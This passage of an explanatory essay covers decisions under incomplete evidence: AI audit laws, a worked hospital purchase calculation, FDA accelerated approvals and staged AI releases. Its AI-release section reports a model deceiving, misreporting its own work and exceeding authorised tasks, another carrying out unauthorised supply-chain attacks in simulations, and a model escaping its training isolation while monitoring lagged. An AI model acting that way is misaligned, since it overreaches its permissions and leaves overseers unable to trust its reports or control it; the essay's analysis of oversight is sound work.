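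Fathom, a group that has lobbied for independent verification, replies in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that evaluators should examine the models themselves, with their own tools and methods, and that somebody other than the developer or the tester should set the standard. That would answer much of the objection, but California's definition of an audit doesn't require it. SB 813 also allows companies to reuse earlier audits done under frameworks such as ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. This saves money, but an audit of management procedures may not test a model.

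Testing a model properly also takes time. NPR reports that SecureBio expected five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release but got four, and had to reduce the scope of its work. According to the standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies can "almost dictate terms" to evaluators, and he wants the law to require evaluations and say how extensive they should be. A minimum testing period would be a good first requirement, since a regulator could easily check whether the company had allowed it.

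Critics also worry that audits favour large firms. A $1 million audit would take 10 percent of revenue at a company earning $10 million, but 0.005 percent at one earning $20 billion. SB 53 avoids most of this problem by reserving its heavier duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train very large models. But those duties don't cover a smaller company with a dangerous model. They wouldn't cover Workado either, so its customers would still depend on the FTC.

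Rules for auditors could also favour large auditing firms. AB 1405 treats licensed accounting firms as already meeting some of its independence requirements, though Arthur Andersen was licensed when it audited Enron. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside the company. Accenture also works with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses, and NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned the possible conflict. If Accenture's work counted as a covered audit under AB 1405, the state would have to decide whether this business relationship could reasonably be expected to impair Accenture's objectivity.

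## Deciding when the evidence is incomplete

A vendor can obey all of these laws and still leave the hospital committee unsure whether to buy. Even after restating the claim, reading about the failed trials and running the program silently for a few months, the committee won't know whether the alerts save lives. Putting off the decision also carries a risk, because patients will go on developing sepsis in the meantime.

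The committee has several choices besides buying the program for every ward and turning it down:

| Option | What the hospital would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Wait for a trial that another hospital is running | Patients go without a program that may work |
| Limited pilot | Turn on the alerts in a few wards | Too few patients to reveal rare harms |
| Restricted users | Send alerts only to a specialist sepsis team | Ordinary staff may do worse with them |
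| Conditional approval | Sign for a year, and renew only if a trial succeeds | The trial may run late while staff come to rely on the program |
| Release with monitoring | Turn on the alerts everywhere, and switch them off if the program misses too many cases | No help against harm that nobody can undo |

### Working through one decision

Suppose that buying the program is worth 100 to the hospital and its patients if the claim is true, and costs them 200 if it is false. Not buying is worth 0. The committee thinks the claim is 60 percent likely to be true, so the average value of deploying the program now is

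0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20

If these were the only two choices, the committee should say no. But it could first run a test that gives the right answer 90 percent of the time, whether the claim is true or false. The test costs 10, including the cost of the delay, and the committee will buy only if the program passes.

| What happens | Chance | Value if it happens | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
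| The claim is true and the program passes | 54% | 100 | 54 |
| The claim is false and the program passes | 4% | −200 | −8 |
| The program fails | 42% | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of the test | | | −10 |
| **Total** | | | **36** |

Testing first is therefore worth 36, compared with −20 for deploying now and 0 for walking away.

If the committee had started out 95 percent sure of the claim, deploying now would be worth 85 and testing first only 74.5. Even after a failed test, the claim would still be 68 percent likely to be true, and deploying breaks even at 67 percent. The committee should therefore deploy whatever the result, so it has no reason to pay for the test.

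If p is the probability that the claim is true, deploying now is worth 300p − 200 and testing first is worth 110p − 30. Testing is the best choice when p is between about 27 and 89 percent. The committee therefore doesn't need to agree on p. A member who thinks the claim is 40 percent likely to be true and one who thinks it is 80 percent likely should both vote for the test.

### Harm that nobody can undo

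The cost of a false claim depends on how soon the hospital can stop using the program. If monitoring would expose the problem after a tenth of the damage, a false claim costs 20 instead of 200. At 60 percent, deploying now is then worth 52 and testing first about 43, so the hospital should turn the program on and watch it closely. (This assumes that the monitoring is free and never stops a program that works.)

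Monitoring doesn't help if the harm is done before anyone notices. A company that lets people download a model can't take it back, for example, and nobody can recall instructions for a weapon. Here is how the sums change at 95 percent confidence when a false claim does much more damage:

| Cost of a false claim | Confidence needed to deploy | Value of deploying now | Value of testing first |
|---|---|---|---|
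| 200 | 67% | 85 | 74.5 |
| 10,000 | 99% | −405 | 25.5 |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | −4,905 | −424.5 |

The second column is L / (L + G), where L is the loss from a false claim and G is the gain from a true one. In the second row, the test that wasn't worth running earlier is now essential. In the last row, a single pass isn't enough, and the decision-maker should refuse. Requiring a pass on two such tests would raise the value to about 7, but only if the tests don't share a flaw.

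These calculations have a serious weakness when the stakes are high, because nobody can reliably tell 99 percent confidence from 99.9 percent. Limiting the possible loss, by restricting who can use the product or what it can do, is usually better than arguing over the exact confidence level.

The answer also depends on whose losses count. A developer that would bear only a tenth of the damage can count a loss of 20 instead of 200. On average, it would then expect to gain 52 by deploying now, even though everyone together would lose 20. This is a good reason not to leave the decision entirely to the developer.

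### Approving drugs first and confirming later

Conditional approval lets a company sell a product on incomplete evidence, subject to later confirmation. The FDA has granted it since 1992 through its accelerated approval pathway, which lets companies sell drugs for serious illnesses based on a surrogate endpoint, provided that they then run a trial to confirm that patients benefit.

Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab shows how the condition can fail. The drug clears plaques of a protein called amyloid from the brain. Biogen ran two large trials of it and stopped both in March 2019, when an early analysis suggested they would fail. With later data included, a high dose slowed patients' decline by 22 percent compared with placebo in one trial, but the other trial showed no benefit. In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence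 that the drug worked. Ten voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes.

The FDA approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021, because it judged that clearing plaques was reasonably likely to help patients. The advisers had not voted on that question. Three of them resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who had studied the Neurontin prosecution. Biogen priced the drug at $56,000 a year, and the FDA gave it until 2030 to report a confirmatory trial. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, then refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials. In January 2024 Biogen gave up on aducanumab, citing commercial reasons, and stopped the confirmatory trial. The public had taken the risk of an early approval and will not find out whether the drug worked. The FDA's reasoning about plaques was plausible, since a similar drug, lecanemab, later slowed decline modestly in a large trial.

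Makena's confirmatory trial finished, but the drug stayed on sale for another four years after the results came out. The FDA approved it in February 2011 to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one. In a trial of 463 women, 37 percent of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55 percent on placebo. In the confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women, the results released in 2019 showed that 11.0 percent of those on Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5 percent on placebo. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in October 2020, the company asked for a hearing, and Makena left the market in April 2023.

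The company objected that most women in the second trial lived outside the United States and were at lower risk than those in the first. The objection was fair, but the early approval was partly responsible for the difference, because American women who could get Makena from their doctors had little reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and simplified the procedure for withdrawing such approvals.

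Two bad cases don't show how the pathway usually works. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) tracked all 90 accelerated approvals for cancer between 2012 and 2020. (A drug can have several approvals, one for each use.) By November 2024, the FDA had confirmed a benefit for 51, 16 were off the market, and 23 still had trials in progress.

Confirmation often means less than a patient would expect, because companies may use another surrogate endpoint in the confirmatory trial. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services*, an analysis of 38 drugs with accelerated approval, found that the confirmatory trials for 23 of them used only surrogate endpoints. Of the 90 cancer approvals, only 27 had evidence that patients lived longer.

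Still, Naci and colleagues estimate that early access to these drugs gave about 179,000 Medicare patients a total of about 76,000 more years of life, or roughly five months each on average. But three approvals, for melanoma and lung cancer, accounted for 68 percent of the gain, and more than half of the patients took drugs that had not been shown to prolong life. Medicare paid an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. The cost per year gained was about $26,000 for melanoma and $4.5 million for breast cancer. These estimates are uncertain because they come from a model that extrapolates from average survival in trials, but no reasonable adjustment would make such different drugs equally worthwhile.

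*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 approvals that the FDA eventually confirmed and found that confirmatory trials tended to finish soonest for the most beneficial drugs. A buyer who agrees to wait for confirmation should therefore set a deadline and treat a missed one as evidence against the product.

### The case against waiting

Patients can die while a regulator waits for evidence. In the early 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell found that many new drugs had reached patients in Britain years before they reached patients in the United States. Critics of the FDA called this the drug lag and blamed the 1962 amendments. Wardell estimated that the beta-blocker practolol, which was unavailable in the United States, could save 10,000 American lives a year.

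Large trials later confirmed that beta-blockers prevent deaths after heart attacks, so he was right about this type of drug. But practolol damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of their abdomens, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Some Americans had probably died because they had no beta-blocker for this purpose, though Americans had also avoided the injuries practolol caused.

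A regulator tends to give too little weight to the harm from delaying a good drug. The families of people killed by Elixir Sulfanilamide knew what had caused the deaths. Nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if a good drug had arrived two years sooner, so their families don't testify to Congress about the delay.

People with AIDS were an exception, because they knew that they were the ones waiting. In October 1988 more than a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters and demanded faster access to experimental drugs. Their reasoning was sound. Someone who expects to die within a year has less to lose from a drug that doesn't work and much more to lose from a delay, so taking the drug now can be the better choice even if a healthy person should wait. The FDA created accelerated approval partly in response to patients like these.

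Some of the activists later saw a drawback to early approval. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group asked the FDA not to grant it to the HIV drug saquinavir, because patients were getting new drugs without learning which ones kept people alive.

Britain's RECOVERY trial showed that patients could sometimes have both. It enrolled its first COVID-19 patient on 19 March 2020, when doctors had no proven treatment and were trying many. A doctor filled in a short online form, and a computer randomly assigned the patient to usual care alone or usual care plus one of several drugs. The drugs shared a control group, so the trial needed less time and fewer patients. The main endpoint was death within 28 days. Death is easy to record and unlikely to be affected by a patient's expectations, so the trial could do without blinding.

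By June, RECOVERY had results from thousands of patients:

| Treatment and patients | Deaths with the drug | Deaths with usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Dexamethasone, on a ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Dexamethasone, on oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| Dexamethasone, not on oxygen | 17.8% | 14.0% |
| Hydroxychloroquine, all patients | 27.0% | 25.0% |

Dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved about one in eight of the patients on ventilators. It didn't help those who needed no oxygen and may have harmed them. A doctor treating a few dozen patients could never have noticed this. Hydroxychloroquine didn't help. The FDA had authorised it for emergency use in March and withdrew the authorisation in June. Tens of thousands of Americans also received plasma from recovered patients through a programme that had no control group, so it couldn't show whether plasma saved lives. RECOVERY later found that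 plasma didn't.

The design worked quickly because the disease was common, patients' outcomes were known within weeks and one health service ran nearly all the hospitals. An Alzheimer's drug would take far longer to test. But the idea works whenever a product can't reach everyone at once. The sepsis vendor can't install its program on twenty wards in a day, so the hospital may as well draw lots to decide which wards get it first and compare them with the wards still waiting. An AI company that releases a model in stages could do the same with its customers.

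### Staged and withheld AI releases

AI developers use most of these options, usually without needing anyone's permission. OpenAI chose to restrict users for GPT-6 Astra, which it put in the "critical" category for cybersecurity in early September 2026. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, this meant that Astra, with suitable tools and access, could find unknown flaws and work out how to attack secure systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released a version that refuses advanced cyber requests and gave the full abilities only to a small group of approved testers.

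This is a sensible way to limit a loss that can't be undone. Security teams get time to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tool, while most customers lose a function they would never have used. It depends on refusals that are hard to bypass and on OpenAI choosing its testers well.

Restricting users does less to stop a model from overstepping on its own, and the evidence on whether Astra would do so was mixed. Astra had done far better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own test of whether models stay within their authorised scope. But in simulations, the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. The Next Web gives the rates as 29.2 percent for Astra and 6.3 percent for Sol, with OpenAI's cyber filters off. Both results may be right, because the tests put the models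 in different situations. The institute's results came out more than three weeks after Astra's release, so early customers had to decide without them.

OpenAI chose to delay its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. The model was also less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between that persistence and staying within limits.

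The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes hold back a product that fails its tests. It is less useful as a precedent because the news accounts include neither the failure rates nor the pass mark, so outsiders can't predict what OpenAI would do with a model that came slightly closer to passing. Google DeepMind included a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in its reliability test in November. A customer considering that model should ask how it did on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed.

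Shelving a release also doesn't remove the risk inside the company. On 20 September a different OpenAI model, which was supposed to be offline during training, found a way to reach a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes but the training run continued for about two and a half more hours.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had tried to settle such decisions in advance. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, listed dangerous abilities and the safeguards each would require. The company committed to pause if a model was about to reach one of these abilities and the safeguards weren't ready. It dropped that commitment in February 2026.

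Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Second, governments had not acted as it had hoped. Third, a company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND, for instance, had described its highest level of security against model theft as "currently not possible".

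The company also argued that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones would set the pace of development, which could make the world less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

This argument lowers the value of saying no in a calculation like the hospital's. A hospital that turns down a bad program protects its patients from it, but if Anthropic holds back a dangerous model and a rival releases a similar one, much of the risk remains. However, every developer can say this about the others, and if they all act on it, nobody ever pauses. Whether the argument justifies Anthropic's choice depends on whether the company's example and research reduce the danger from its rivals by more than its competing with them adds. That is very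 hard to measure, and Anthropic has a large financial interest in the answer.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still commits the company to delaying a highly capable model in two situations. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will wait until it can too. Anthropic itself judges whether either situation applies. Anthropic (2026) also clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

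Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they were unhappy about the change at first. They thought the old promise had made it embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and that a report of unacceptable risk would draw much less attention than an actual pause. They came to see the new policy more favourably, partly because it requires regular public risk reports and partly because they had never thought a pause likely. The old policy also had a footnote that let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors didn't have similar ones. And it discouraged the company from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, since that would trigger burdensome duties.

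Other critics were angrier, mainly because they had believed the promise. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his post replied that Anthropic employees had explicitly told him this more than a dozen times. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders now think the company has broken its commitments.

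Karnofsky (2024) had already argued, in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, that companies should adopt imperfect rules early and improve them, because mature risk management could take decades. This is a good argument for changing a badly chosen threshold, but a less convincing one for removing the promise to pause, since such a promise is valuable to outsiders mainly because it will hold when it becomes hard to keep.

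Nine months later Anthropic did delay a model, without any rule requiring it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) said that stopping AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable" but that the industry needed to slow down. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company moved the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and that it was moving more than 100 additional staff to safety work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models, which Mathur doesn't mention.

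A six-week delay is meaningful when leading US companies are often only a few months apart, and it counts against the view that Anthropic will never let safety interfere with business. But the company chose the length of the delay and will decide when it has done enough. It will also trial a 14-day wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Amodei proposed an industry-wide wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days when a model is significantly more powerful (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

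Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects the company to notice this, or to stop if it does. The promise would mean much more if Anthropic named the test results that would make it stop and let someone else decide whether the tests had produced them.

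### Writing the decision down

When a committee approves a program on incomplete evidence, it should write down what would change its mind, and do so before users come to depend on the program. The record should include a numerical threshold, a person with the authority to act on it, a time limit, and a default for when the promised evidence doesn't arrive. Makena stayed on sale because the FDA had to win a case for removing it. If the hospital's approval expires on a fixed date, the vendor has to make the case for continuing.

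The cutoff for switching off a program should be strict enough to stop a bad one without stopping a good one by chance. Suppose a hospital will switch off a sepsis detection program if it catches fewer than 70 of the first 100 cases. A program that truly catches 80 percent of cases would fail this check less than 1 percent of the time, while one that catches 60 percent would fail about 97 percent of the time.

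A record for the sepsis program might look like this, with invented results:

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Claim** | On adult general wards, release 3.2, alerting at a score of 6 or more, catches at least 70 percent of sepsis cases two hours or more before the antibiotic order, with at most five false alarms for each true one. |
| **Evidence** | In a silent run on our own wards, it caught 121 of 150 cases in time (81 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 74 to 86) and gave four false alarms for each true one. The vendor's full list shows trials at eight hospitals, of which four succeeded. |
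| **Gaps** | We don't know whether the alerts reduce deaths. The vendor hasn't explained the four failures. Nobody has tested release 3.3 here. |
| **Decision** | Show alerts to staff on 10 of our 20 wards, drawn by lot, and record them silently on the other 10. Approval expires after six months unless this committee renews it. |
| **Trigger for reversal** | The chief nurse will switch off the alerts within 24 hours if the program catches fewer than 70 of the first 100 cases on the silent wards in time, if false alarms exceed five for each true one over any month, if an alert contributes to serious harm, or if the vendor changes the program without our agreement. |
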